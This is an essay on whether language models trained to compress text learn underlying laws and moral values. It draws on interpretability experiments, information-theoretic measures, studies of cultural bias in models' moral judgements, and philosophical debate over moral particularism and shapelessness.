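Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A model that had found this law should need few examples to learn to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave their model 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions implied. The program found a different wrong law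 for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when they ran it on a model that had been given the masses, relative positions and velocities directly.

So a model can predict almost perfectly without having found the law behind its data. But a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced part of this failure to the way the first experiment encoded positions. It had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones, and the model never fully learned which were close together. It represented the points of a circular orbit as four blurred clouds. Because the model could not measure distances accurately, it had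 little chance of finding a law about distance.

They gave their own models plain numbers instead, and added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up until the planet fell into the sun. Then they varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, the model learned something like Kepler's account, since probes could read off the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it learned something like Newton's, and probes could read off the force (about 0.999) better than the ellipse (about 0.9).

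The physics explains why two positions lead to Newton. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The last term is the effect of gravity. Without it, the planet would continue in a straight line at the same speed. A model that predicts well from only two positions almost has to calculate something equivalent to the force. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law, so their choice gave the model considerable help in finding it.

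The models with longer memories also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This counts against the expectation that better compression leads to deeper laws, since the better predictors had learned the shallower description. Kepler's ellipses were sufficient in both experiments because the simulated planets do not attract one another. Real planets do, so learning a deeper law could improve the predictions of a model trained on precise enough records of them. How deep a law a model learns depends on its design and on what helps it predict its training data.

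### Concepts, facts and principles

In an earlier paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) sorted evidence of this kind and distinguished three tiers.

The lowest is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appears whether the input names the Golden Gate Bridge, describes it in another language or shows a picture of it. When they amplified the pattern, the model kept bringing up the bridge, and gave it as the answer when asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's.

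The next kind is state-of-the-world understanding, in which the model links such concepts in ways that match the facts, for example by connecting Marie Curie with being a physicist. Beckmann and Queloz also place Othello-GPT here, since it updates its internal representation of the board after every move.

The highest tier is principled understanding, in which one principle replaces many separate facts. Their main example is a small model that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. On that clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 minus 113 is 13. At first the model memorised the sums in its training set and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

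Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed. The model had come to treat each number as an angle, a fraction of a full turn, and to add angles with standard formulas such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Because a full turn leads back to the starting point, the model doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113. It learned this method only when training penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions much as a higher λ does in Queloz and Beckmann's formula. In other experiments on such sudden improvements, a model's complexity rose while it was memorising and fell as it began to generalise. These are the clearest cases of a model getting simpler by finding the real structure of its subject, which is what the argument from compression needs.

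Large language models are messier. When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the answer at about 92 and another found its last digit, 5, which together gave 95. Beckmann and Queloz call these parallel mechanisms and regard them as the norm. They do not think this rules out understanding, since a model has less need for economy than a person does. That is reasonable if the mechanisms cover every case. But we can be less confident that rules of thumb, rather than a principle, will hold in cases unlike the training data, and those cases best test whether a model has learned the structure of the subject or only the structure of the text.

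### Epiplexity

In all these experiments, researchers looked for a structure they already had in mind. Entropy cannot measure how much structure a body of data contains without that structure being specified first. A page of random letters has no structure to learn, but it takes more bits to encode than a page of a novel.

Moshe Koppel proposed a measure called sophistication in 1988. It splits the description of a string into two parts, a set that contains the string and the string's position in that set. If nothing else distinguishes the string from a typical member of the set, the first part contains all the structure. Sophistication is the length of the shortest such first part. A random string has very little sophistication, because "all strings of this length" is a short description. But the measure assumes unlimited computing time, and no one can prove that any particular string has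 more than a modest amount of sophistication.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add a time limit. Among all the programs P that can assign probabilities to data X within a time T, they pick the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E stands for the average over the data the source might produce. This is description length again, L(M) + L(D|M). They call the first term, for the best program, epiplexity, and the second time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited time can extract, and the entropy is what still looks random to that observer.

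For example, the alternating string 010101… has almost no epiplexity and almost no entropy. The output of a good pseudorandom generator also has almost no epiplexity, but its entropy is close to the maximum. A short program produced that output, but no one can discover the program in a reasonable time, so the output is noise for practical purposes.

An observer with limited time can also find more structure than the source contains. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited time could predict the grid by applying the rules, but one with limited time would do better to learn about the shapes that appear on it, such as gliders, which travel across the grid. These shapes are not part of the rules.

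Researchers can estimate epiplexity from the training of a neural network. Early in training, the network needs more bits to encode each piece of data than it does at the end, because it has not yet learned the patterns. The sum of those extra bits roughly measures how much the network has learned.

The figure does not show what structure the network has absorbed. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. It would count the stenographer's conventions as well as Kepler's laws. Epiplexity can therefore help support the first half of the second premise, that good compression requires finding structure, but it cannot establish the third premise.

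### Where the right answer comes from

To establish that, someone has to compare the model with an independent description of the subject. Nanda and colleagues could do this because they knew the rules of Othello, and Vafa and colleagues could because they knew the law of gravity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe works only if one already knows what to look for. A probe for a moral concept likewise depends on someone deciding which cases fall under it.

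It is not obvious what could play this part for values. One candidate is a moral theory, such as the utilitarian view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. But if a model's verdicts departed from that theory, many philosophers would say the theory was wrong. Surveys are a better candidate for stated values, since they record people's judgments independently of the model's training text. Yet a survey is more like a list of moves than a picture of the board, because it contains people's verdicts and the pattern behind them still has to be inferred. No such record exists for reflective values.

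A more modest check does not need a complete theory. Vafa and colleagues only had to know which games ended in the same position to see whether a model gave the same label to the same board. Similarly, people who disagree about ethics can often agree that two cases are morally alike. If a man gives a woman figures he knows are false, he has lied whether his name is Peter or Paul. A model whose verdict changed with the name would be responding to the text. But this kind of agreement is missing in the cases people argue about. If the man gave her false figures to spare her a night of worry, people would disagree about whether this changes how wrong the lie was.

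## What good compression of moral talk rewards

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the total code length of the training text, and a moral verdict such as "wrong" counts toward that total in the same way as a street name or a comma. What a model learns about morality from prediction alone therefore depends on how many bits moral knowledge saves, and on which kind of moral knowledge saves them.

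### A small share of a large total

Suppose one word in 10,000 depends on a moral verdict, as "lie" does in the sentence about the false figures, and a model that has learned the pattern behind such verdicts saves 1 bit on each of these words. If the model would otherwise need an average of 2.5 bits a word, 10,000 words would take 25,000 bits. Learning the pattern would save 1 of those bits, or 0.004%, and lower the average to 2.4999 bits a word.

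A developer who saw that improvement in compression would have no reason to attribute it to ethics, since predicting commas slightly better could shorten the compressed text as much. A model could even compress text very well overall while treating moral verdicts as noise.

The same saving is large over a whole training corpus. In 10 trillion words, a billion would depend on a moral verdict, so the saving would be a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. By the standard of description length, a model should include a mechanism for moral judgement if describing the mechanism takes less than that. That much space could hold about 62 million weights at two bytes each, or the plain text of some 200 long books, far more than any moral theory anyone has written down. A mechanism for moral judgement could therefore be extremely complicated and still reduce the total description length.

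A model may get some of that bit from nearby wording rather than moral judgement, though. A narrator who writes "to his shame" has already revealed the verdict. If cues like this supply nine-tenths of each bit, the remaining tenth adds up to only 12.5 megabytes. But much of what moral judgement requires has other uses. A model that keeps track of what people want, know and have promised can also better predict gossip, detective stories and divorce proceedings, so the savings on verdicts would not have to justify those abilities on their own. This arithmetic doesn't show what a particular model has learned. Finding out would require measuring the code length of the verdict words separately, in passages where nothing nearby reveals the verdict.

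### Predicting opinion

Take the man who gives a woman false figures to spare her a night of worry. Suppose, again for illustration, that 70% of the writers who discuss the case call the lie wrong and 30% call it permissible. If nothing else in the text indicates which verdict is coming, the best compressor predicts 70/30, and its average code length is

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits a verdict.

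A model that is 99% confident in "permissible" needs

0.7 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 4.66 bits.

If the lie really is permissible, the confident model is right about the ethics, but it still needs 4.66 bits, and further training would push it towards 70/30. Equal confidence in "wrong", the majority's answer, takes about 2 bits. Training discourages that confidence too, because it rewards predicting what people say, regardless of who is right.

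A compressor also has to predict the mistakes in text on other subjects. But a false belief about how much weight a beam can bear may eventually lead to a report of a collapse, which a model can predict better if it represents the facts. A false belief about white lies need not lead to any event that everyone would accept as a correction.

A model that predicts the 70/30 split in what people say has learned a fact about their stated values. That fact is not enough to establish their reflective values, because the 30% might have thought harder about the case.

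### Predicting a particular writer

A defender of the argument can reply that a language model rarely has to predict the average writer, because the earlier part of a text usually contains clues about who wrote it. Suppose half the writers belong to a group in which 95% call the lie wrong, and half to a group in which 45% do. The overall split is still 70/30, but a model that can tell the groups apart needs only about 0.64 bits per verdict, so training rewards working out who is writing.

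*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its imaginary authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote each one. A probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity partway through an article. When he set that activity to the average for one type, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. Andreas argues that we should not expect such a model, taken as a whole, to hold any belief about the propositions, because the beliefs belong to the authors it represents. On this view, a base model represents an opinion about white lies only when some text supplies a speaker to hold it.

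Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, found a moral version of this in the language models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT. Simmons prompted the models to explain, as a liberal or as a conservative, why acts in 3,000 short scenarios were moral or immoral, then used dictionaries to count words connected with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists had reported that American liberals appeal mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five. The models' vocabulary shifted in the expected direction in 49 of 60 comparisons, and the 11 exceptions were all smaller than one percentage point. OPT showed the effect even though it had no post-training.

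The prompts fixed the verdict in advance, so the models produced justifications for either side. Doing this takes some knowledge of which reasons go with which politics. But word counts are a crude measure of that knowledge, since a model could do well on them just by using "sacred" more often after "conservative". In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found that base models already represent the five concerns separately, in a way that fits how people label moral comments. This gives some reason to think the models have learned more than word associations.

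#### A careful speaker

The defender's reply is most promising when the speaker is careful. If a text opens like the work of a patient, well-informed judge, a good predictor should continue with the verdict such a judge would reach, even if most writers would disagree. Sutskever's suggestion about a person of great insight and wisdom relies on this, and using it may well produce better answers from a model than asking the question alone.

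However, the training text contains no independent record of who judges well. It contains the work of writers who sound careful or whom other people call wise, and a compressor learns to predict what they write. If nine in ten of these writers shared a prejudice, the best prediction would give that prejudice a probability of 90%. When careful writers disagree about the white lie, the compressor still learns only what share of them hold each view.

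Imitators sometimes do better than everyone they imitate. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games, and it sometimes outplayed every player in them. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, which means choosing the most likely move nearly every time. Different players make different blunders, so the most likely move tends to be sound.

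Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, took this further with invented facts. Each of 100 simulated experts had about 20% of the facts right and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing got more than 80% right when it always gave its most likely answer. When it picked answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it did little better than a single expert.

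For the white lie, this method turns a 70/30 prediction into "wrong" every time, which is an improvement only if the majority is right. The method removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors that most people share, and moral errors are often shared. People who defended slavery in slave-owning societies, for example, made many of the same mistakes.

Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions, but show that a model can still outperform its sources if people write mostly about what they know, as when lawyers write most of the text about law. For this to work with two experts, the one who is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. There is no obvious reason to expect this in ethics, where almost everyone has a view on white lies and the most prolific writers need not be the wisest.

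Imitators can also combine what different people know. A model might combine one writer's principle about consent with another's knowledge of how a sedative affects memory, and reach a verdict that neither had considered. This seems the most promising way to get from stated values towards reflective ones. But Abreu and colleagues could check their model's answers because they had made up the facts themselves, and nobody has a set of known correct answers for ethics.

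### What training discards

A model's weights are much smaller than the text it trained on, so they cannot hold all of it. Arithmetic coding can still restore a text exactly, because the encoded file contains whatever the model failed to predict. Without that file, some of the text cannot be recovered, so the weights alone are a lossy compression.

Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* explains that a JPEG drops subtle variations in colour that people barely notice, and an MP3 drops sounds they cannot hear. Whether the loss matters depends on the purpose, since an MP3 recording of a dog whistle would probably leave out the whistle.

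A base model's purpose is to predict what comes next. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, analyse its training with a theory called the information bottleneck. Let X be the text so far, Y the text that follows and Z the model's internal representation. The best representation minimises

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z).

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing saves in describing another, and β sets how much prediction matters compared with brevity. An ideal representation keeps whatever helps predict the continuation and drops everything else.

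Conklin and colleagues followed OLMo2, an open model with 7 billion weights, through its training. At first, its representations gained information about the text to come. Then they slowly lost information about the text so far and approached the theoretical limit. A version with 1 billion weights went through the first phase but did not approach the limit in the second. Across 47 models, those closer to the limit tended to score higher on standard tests (correlation 0.52).

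If this account is right, a moral distinction survives training to the extent that it affects what people write next. Suppose one man tells his wife the truth because he thinks he owes it to her, and another because he is afraid of being found out. Novelists often write about this difference, so representing it helps a model predict novels. A distinction that people almost never draw in writing would tend to disappear, even if they would care about it once someone pointed it out. Vafa and colleagues found a similar loss in Othello, where their model confused different boards that allowed the same moves.

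Conklin and colleagues measured very short stretches of text, counting combinations of at most four tokens because longer ones recur too rarely. A verdict in a novel may depend on a promise made 50 pages earlier, and their figures do not measure how much of such long-range information a model keeps.

Much is also missing from the training data itself. Conklin calls the internet a "biased" sample of human language, which is itself only a partial record of what people think. People seldom write down what they take for granted, such as not robbing a sleeping stranger they walk past.

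Post-training then rewards answers that people prefer, which changes what information is worth keeping. Conklin and colleagues found that post-training can add information about those preferences while hardly changing how much the model retains overall. They conclude that post-training modifies a broad compression that prediction has already produced.

### Whose verdicts the text contains

The 70% in the example is a share of text, so someone who posts a hundred comments is counted a hundred times and someone who never writes is not counted.

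*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers OpenAI's GPT gave to World Values Survey questions with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70). The paper attributes this mainly to the training text, because English dominates it and about 3.6 billion people had no internet access. It adds that developers' attempts to remove harmful output may also have contributed. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports a drift in values in an early GPT-3 with little post-training, which suggests that the text is at least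 partly responsible.

*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Aliah Zewail and colleagues, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers asked several GPT models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about morality, and compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as Canada and underestimated it in others, including Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The participants answered online, so they may not have been typical of their countries. Even so, the result weakens the defender's reply that a model that answers like an American by default might still know what Moroccans think, because the researchers had told the models whose answers to predict.

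Questioning a model in the local language does not solve the problem either. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, put survey questions to gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, in the languages of the countries surveyed. Its answers varied with the language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they are. On bribery and fare-dodging, the model was much stricter than people in almost every country.

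Models can also miss the range of opinion within a single community. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each dilemma had about 32 verdicts from other users. The researchers had a model reword the posts, to make memorised answers less likely, then asked ten assistants for as many verdicts as people had given. The assistants agreed with people when nearly everyone gave the same verdict, but when people were evenly split, GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. Even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable", where a good compressor of the forum would have predicted the split.

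The assistants also gave a narrower range of reasons. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of those they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people, and autonomy alone made up 22.3%, compared with 5.5%. Comparing ten models with a crowd of people is a little unfair, since any one writer has favourite themes.

A model that gives a narrow answer may still have learned a lot. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write checklists of what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover. Claude Opus 4.6's checklists captured 89% of the content of human experts' checklists, while its ordinary answers scored 71% against the same expert checklists. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 86% and 54%.

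Russo and colleagues also drew out more of the range of verdicts by giving the model, for each verdict, a few values sampled from those that people tend to raise on that topic. The average gap fell to 8 percentage points, from 22 for the best earlier method, which pooled the answers of several models. Some of the improvement came from the human data in the prompts, but the model still had to work out what those values implied in each case. All the models in this study were assistants. Predicting raw forum comments trains a base model to match the spread of verdicts, so the gap may come more from post-training than from compression.

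## Whether moral concepts have a pattern that can be compressed

The fourth premise requires people's moral verdicts to follow a pattern that takes less space to describe than the verdicts do. Philosophers debated a similar question long before language models existed. Generalists think principles are the best way to understand morality, and particularists deny this.

### Reasons that change direction

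Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give an example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that it was wrong. Then we learn that keeping it would have cost a life, and we decide that breaking it was right. Later we learn that many more people died because the promise was broken, and we judge that it was wrong after all. A rule against breaking promises would need an exception for saving lives, and then an exception to that exception.

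Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, goes further. W. D. Ross had held that some features, such as breaking a promise, always count against an act, even when other considerations outweigh them. Dancy argues instead that whether a feature counts for or against an act depends on the situation, a view he calls holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's humor can be a reason to make it at a dinner, a reason not to make it at a funeral, and no reason either way during a fire drill. In his own entry for the same encyclopedia, *Moral Particularism*, Dancy calls principles "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need.

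Holism alone does not make verdicts impossible to compress. When a staircase light has a switch at each end, pushing the downstairs switch up turns the light on if the upstairs switch is down, and off if the upstairs switch is up, so "up" has no fixed effect. Yet one short rule covers every case, because the light is on whenever the switches differ and off whenever they match. Jokes might work similarly, if what matters is whether the joke would cheer people up or hurt them. A particularist needs a stronger claim than holism to threaten the fourth premise.

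### Shapelessness

The shapelessness thesis says that the things a moral term applies to share no feature that anyone could state in non-moral terms. It goes back to a 1981 paper by John McDowell. Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, a relation they call supervenience. In principle, then, one could list all the cruel acts in non-moral terms. McDowell argued that someone who had such a list might still be unable to see from those descriptions how to continue it.

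Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Margaret Little's examples of cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt and leaving a friend off a guest list by mistake can all be cruel, but a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not being cruel. Little thinks no one can say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty.

In terms of compression, shapelessness would mean that no description of a moral concept in non-moral terms is shorter than a list of its cases. Suppose someone has described a million acts in non-moral terms, and half of them are cruel. Listing which acts are cruel takes one bit per act, or a million bits in total. Even a rule that got only 95% of the acts right could do better. If the rule took 10,000 bits to state, correcting its mistakes would take about 0.286 bits per act, for a total of about 296,000 bits. Cruel acts could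 therefore be easy to compress even if no feature is common to all of them. To defeat the fourth premise, shapelessness would have to be a much stronger claim than the one most particularists defend.

Väyrynen makes the ordinary version of the shapelessness thesis more precise. It concerns everything a term correctly applies to, including merely possible cases, and not just what the term means. It also concerns what is possible in principle, so a pattern too complicated for anyone to put into words would still count. Philosophers' failure to define cruelty therefore does not show that cruelty is shapeless. Väyrynen found no direct argument for the thesis in the literature. The strongest conclusion he saw anyone explicitly defend was that, for all we know, the thesis is true.

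He also doubts that the problem is unique to ethics. "Horse", "red" and "painful" are hard to define in other terms too. Language models predict talk about horses well without a definition, so the lack of one for "cruel" is no special reason for pessimism. And some evaluative words may follow a clear pattern once the context is fixed. Suppose being selfish means preferring one's own happiness to a sufficiently larger gain for others, and the context settles how much larger. Then anyone can work out who is selfish without already having the concept.

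A language model also has an advantage over the person with McDowell's list, because it can often infer a verdict from other moral words nearby. Moral discourse would therefore be partly compressible even if cruelty had no shape. Shapelessness would limit compression most in passages that describe an act neutrally, where the model has to infer the verdict from the facts.

### The argument from learning

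Jackson, Pettit and Smith think moral terms must have a shape, because people can learn them. Tsu (2012) sets out their reasoning in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*.

1. People learn a term such as "wrong" from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases, of which there is no end.
3. No finite person could do this by memorising the cases one at a time.
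4. So the cases must have something in common that learners pick up.

A memorised list of cases would fail on new ones just as the table of falling distances did.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains how the three philosophers argue from this to moral principles. By supervenience, if an act is right, any act that matches it in every non-moral respect, including its surroundings, is also right. So if N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on are the full non-moral descriptions of all the right acts, any act that fits one of them is right. This is still only McDowell's list, written as one very long sentence. The argument from learning is supposed to show that the Ns have something in common, which would turn the list into a principle.

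The common feature may be complicated. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that games seem to share no single feature, only overlapping resemblances, like members of a family. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that if every game has at least one of the features F₁, F₂ and F₃, then all games share the feature of having F₁ or F₂ or F₃.

They also argue that we apply words to things because of what those things are like. For example, people who defend abortion but oppose infanticide are expected to point to a difference between the two. If right acts had nothing in common, it would be very hard to believe that people apply "right" to them so consistently.

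### Learning without a common feature

Tsu offers several replies on the particularists' behalf, including one from Jay Garfield. Garfield argues that because human minds are limited, a feature people can learn would have to be short and clear, yet nobody has produced one even for "game". This is a good objection to short principles but a weaker one to patterns in general, because children learn to speak grammatically years before they can state a rule of grammar, if they ever can.

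Other replies describe ways to learn a word without finding a feature common to everything it covers. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people took longer to recognise a penguin as a bird than to recognise a robin as one. This suggests that they compare animals with typical birds instead of checking for a shared feature. John Horty's work on default reasoning describes another way, using rules that allow exceptions. Someone told that Tweety is a bird will infer that Tweety flies, but will take it back on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

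If people learn "wrong" in either of these ways, the final step of the argument from learning does not follow. But neither reply shows that moral verdicts can't be compressed. "Birds fly, except penguins, ostriches and a few others" is far shorter than a list of every bird with a note on whether it flies. A short description of a prototype can also sort a great many cases. Particularists who accept either proposal can keep shapelessness as Tsu defines it, but moral verdicts would still have enough of a pattern to be compressed.

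Tsu gives the example of jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They differ in structure and chemical composition, yet people apply the word consistently to both. Tsu concludes that consistent use does not require natural similarity, at least on some measures of similarity. All jade does share the feature of being jadeite or nephrite, but Tsu considers this trivial, just as nobody would codify morality by observing that certain wrong acts are all either stealing or killing. For compression, however, a list of two minerals is an excellent pattern because it is so short. A list of a billion unrelated kinds of act would be a very poor one, and the argument from learning gives a reason to think that people do not store such a list.

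McDowell's own view of moral concepts suggests a more troubling reply, that the pattern might lie in people's responses to acts and not in the acts. In Tsu's example, an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why they count as piety. On this view, learning the concept requires sharing a way of life with the people who use it, including their sense of what is funny, outrageous or forgivable.

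A language model might be able to learn moral concepts even though it does not share anyone's way of life. If people's shared interests and feelings produce their moral verdicts, a description of those interests and feelings could be much shorter than a list of the verdicts, and people write about them constantly. Debbie Roberts, whom Väyrynen quotes, finds it implausible that an outsider could learn to mimic insiders' use of a moral concept without engaging with their evaluations. A model that correctly identified new examples of filial piety would be evidence against her, unless it had come to share the insiders' outlook by reading so much of their writing.

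### How long the pattern might be

There are at least three positions on this question. Moral verdicts may follow no pattern, so that each one has to be learned separately. They may follow a pattern that is shorter than the list of verdicts but much too long for anyone to state. Or they may follow a pattern that people can state as principles, as utilitarians believe.

If some form of the argument from learning succeeds, it shows that there is a pattern. It does not show that the pattern is short, since Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow it to be enormously complex. Particularists can also accept that there is a pattern. Dancy, a particularist, answered the argument by appealing to Rosch's prototypes.

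A network with 7 billion weights takes up as much space as the plain text of more than 20,000 long books, so it could hold a pattern that no one could write down. If such a network predicts moral verdicts on cases unlike those in its training text, that is evidence of a pattern. The pattern might still be short enough to state, because a large network can contain a simple rule that nobody has noticed. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 used a neat method, but researchers had to analyze its internal workings to discover this.

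Richard Holton's version of particularism would be harder to test. He suggests that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. If he is right, any finite network will misjudge some cases, though perhaps only cases that no one will ever write about.

### Practical wisdom without rules

Particularists often trace their view to Aristotle, who wrote that moral generalisations hold only for the most part and that judgement about particular cases "depends on perception". Scholars disagree about whether this makes him a particularist, but his account of practical wisdom, the ability to see the right thing to do in a given situation, has encouraged the idea that no set of rules could replace a wise person's judgement.

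Churchland, in *Rules* (2015), describes how judgement without rules might work. He thinks moral knowledge consists of the strengths of the connections between neurons, which experience gradually adjusts. Understanding a situation means matching it to a prototype learned from earlier ones. A schoolgirl who sees Johnny slipping a banana out of Michael's lunch bag recognises a theft. She immediately expects that Michael will be upset and that there will be a fight if nobody steps in. If she learns that Michael had stolen the banana from Johnny that morning, she switches to another prototype.

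Churchland's evidence includes a relative, Aunt Betty, who lost all use of language after a stroke. She could no longer understand or state a rule, but she still comforted crying children and divided pastries fairly. He also describes a congressman who defended displaying the Ten Commandments in a courthouse but could name only three when a television host asked him to list them. These stories make it hard to believe that people act well by consulting rules they could recite. However, an observer might be able to describe regularities in Aunt Betty's behaviour that she could not, so the stories do not show that the pattern in what people do is impossible to state.

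In Churchland's simplified diagram of a network that recognises emotions, 4,096 cells register a picture of a face and pass signals to 80 cells, which pass them on to five, one for each emotion. The network performs lossy compression without any stated rules, discarding most of the information in the picture and keeping what shows whether the person is happy or sad.

Queloz and Beckmann's account of understanding implies that tacit skill, such as practical wisdom or a chess grandmaster's judgement, compresses too. A wise woman who has dealt with a limited number of family quarrels can still give good advice about the next one. What she has learned must be more compact than a list of all the quarrels she could handle. So even if Aristotle was right that rules cannot capture practical wisdom, it may still be compressible.

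Churchland's account gives less support for treating text as a source of moral knowledge. He argues that chimpanzees and wolves, which have no language, have a moral order, and that people acquire their moral skills through years of living with others. Some of what Aunt Betty knew, such as how a child's face looks just before he cries, may seldom appear in writing in any detail.

### A network that judged Jack and Jill

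Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini examined this suggestion in a 2013 paper about a very small network. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 units that serve as short-term memory, and one output unit. It receives each case one phrase at a time. Each case describes Jack or Jill killing the other or allowing the other to die, with various motives and consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases to answer 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible, then tested it on 267 others.

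Some of the cases resemble a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape a burden of this kind as permissible, and killing someone to escape it as impermissible. After training on only four cases of each type, the network classified all 33 test cases of each type as intended.

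He then tested the phrases separately. The network classified "Jack kills Jill", which was not among the training cases, as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless input and kept freedom from the burden as the consequence, the network classified the case as permissible. Killing seemed to push the classification towards impermissible and freedom towards permissible, with killing outweighing freedom when both were present. The network's internal activity mostly fitted this reading. Adding killing or revenge to a case tended to move it towards the impermissible cases, while adding self-defence tended to move it the other way.

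Guarini concludes that the network relied on something like Ross's principles, in which a feature counts for or against an act without settling the verdict on its own. He thinks any learner must work this way. If features didn't usually count in the same direction, what someone learned from one combination wouldn't help with the next, and we would be "massive lookup tables". This objection applies only to extreme holism. Dancy's version allows a feature to have a default direction that the context can reverse.

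The network does not literally compress the verdicts, since it has roughly 800 connection weights and a plain list of all 326 verdicts would take at most 326 bits. The evidence for a pattern is its success on cases outside its training set. But this may only be a pattern in Guarini's own verdicts, since he decided which answers were correct. He also chose the morally relevant features and gave them to the network. He points out that rape and slavery both violate a person's autonomy, yet the network would not detect anything in common between "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey". A language model has to detect such connections in ordinary prose, so its success on new cases would be more impressive.

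### Use and rightness

Delphi, released in 2021, learned from a much larger set of verdicts. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, it was trained on millions of moral judgements by Americans, and human raters accepted 92.1% of its answers. It could also handle questions that probably no one had asked before. For example, it said it was wrong to "beat up an ocelot for toys". These results would be hard to explain if people's verdicts followed no pattern.

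But when the psychologist Joseph Austerweil questioned Delphi, it approved of killing one person to save 100 others and disapproved of killing one person to save 101, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* People disagree about whether such a killing is ever right, but hardly anyone thinks that saving one more person makes it worse. A system can evidently match people's verdicts most of the time and still depend on details of wording that have no moral importance.

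A better predictor would not make this mistake, but it could still learn how people use the word "wrong" without learning what is wrong. Suppose that almost everyone who writes in some society calls it wrong for a daughter to refuse the husband her father has chosen. A model could learn this pattern and apply it perfectly to new families. If those writers are mistaken, the model has found a real pattern in how they use "wrong", but like them, it applies the word to acts that aren't wrong. Väyrynen notes that people who fully understand a moral term can still misapply it in this way.

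The argument from learning has a similar gap. People largely agree about how to extend moral words to new cases, and this observable agreement suggests a pattern in their usage. To conclude that rightness itself has a pattern, Jackson, Pettit and Smith also have to assume that people usually apply the words correctly. The gap is smaller on McDowell's view, which ties correct use to the responses of competent users, but someone would still have to decide whether the fathers or the daughters were competent.

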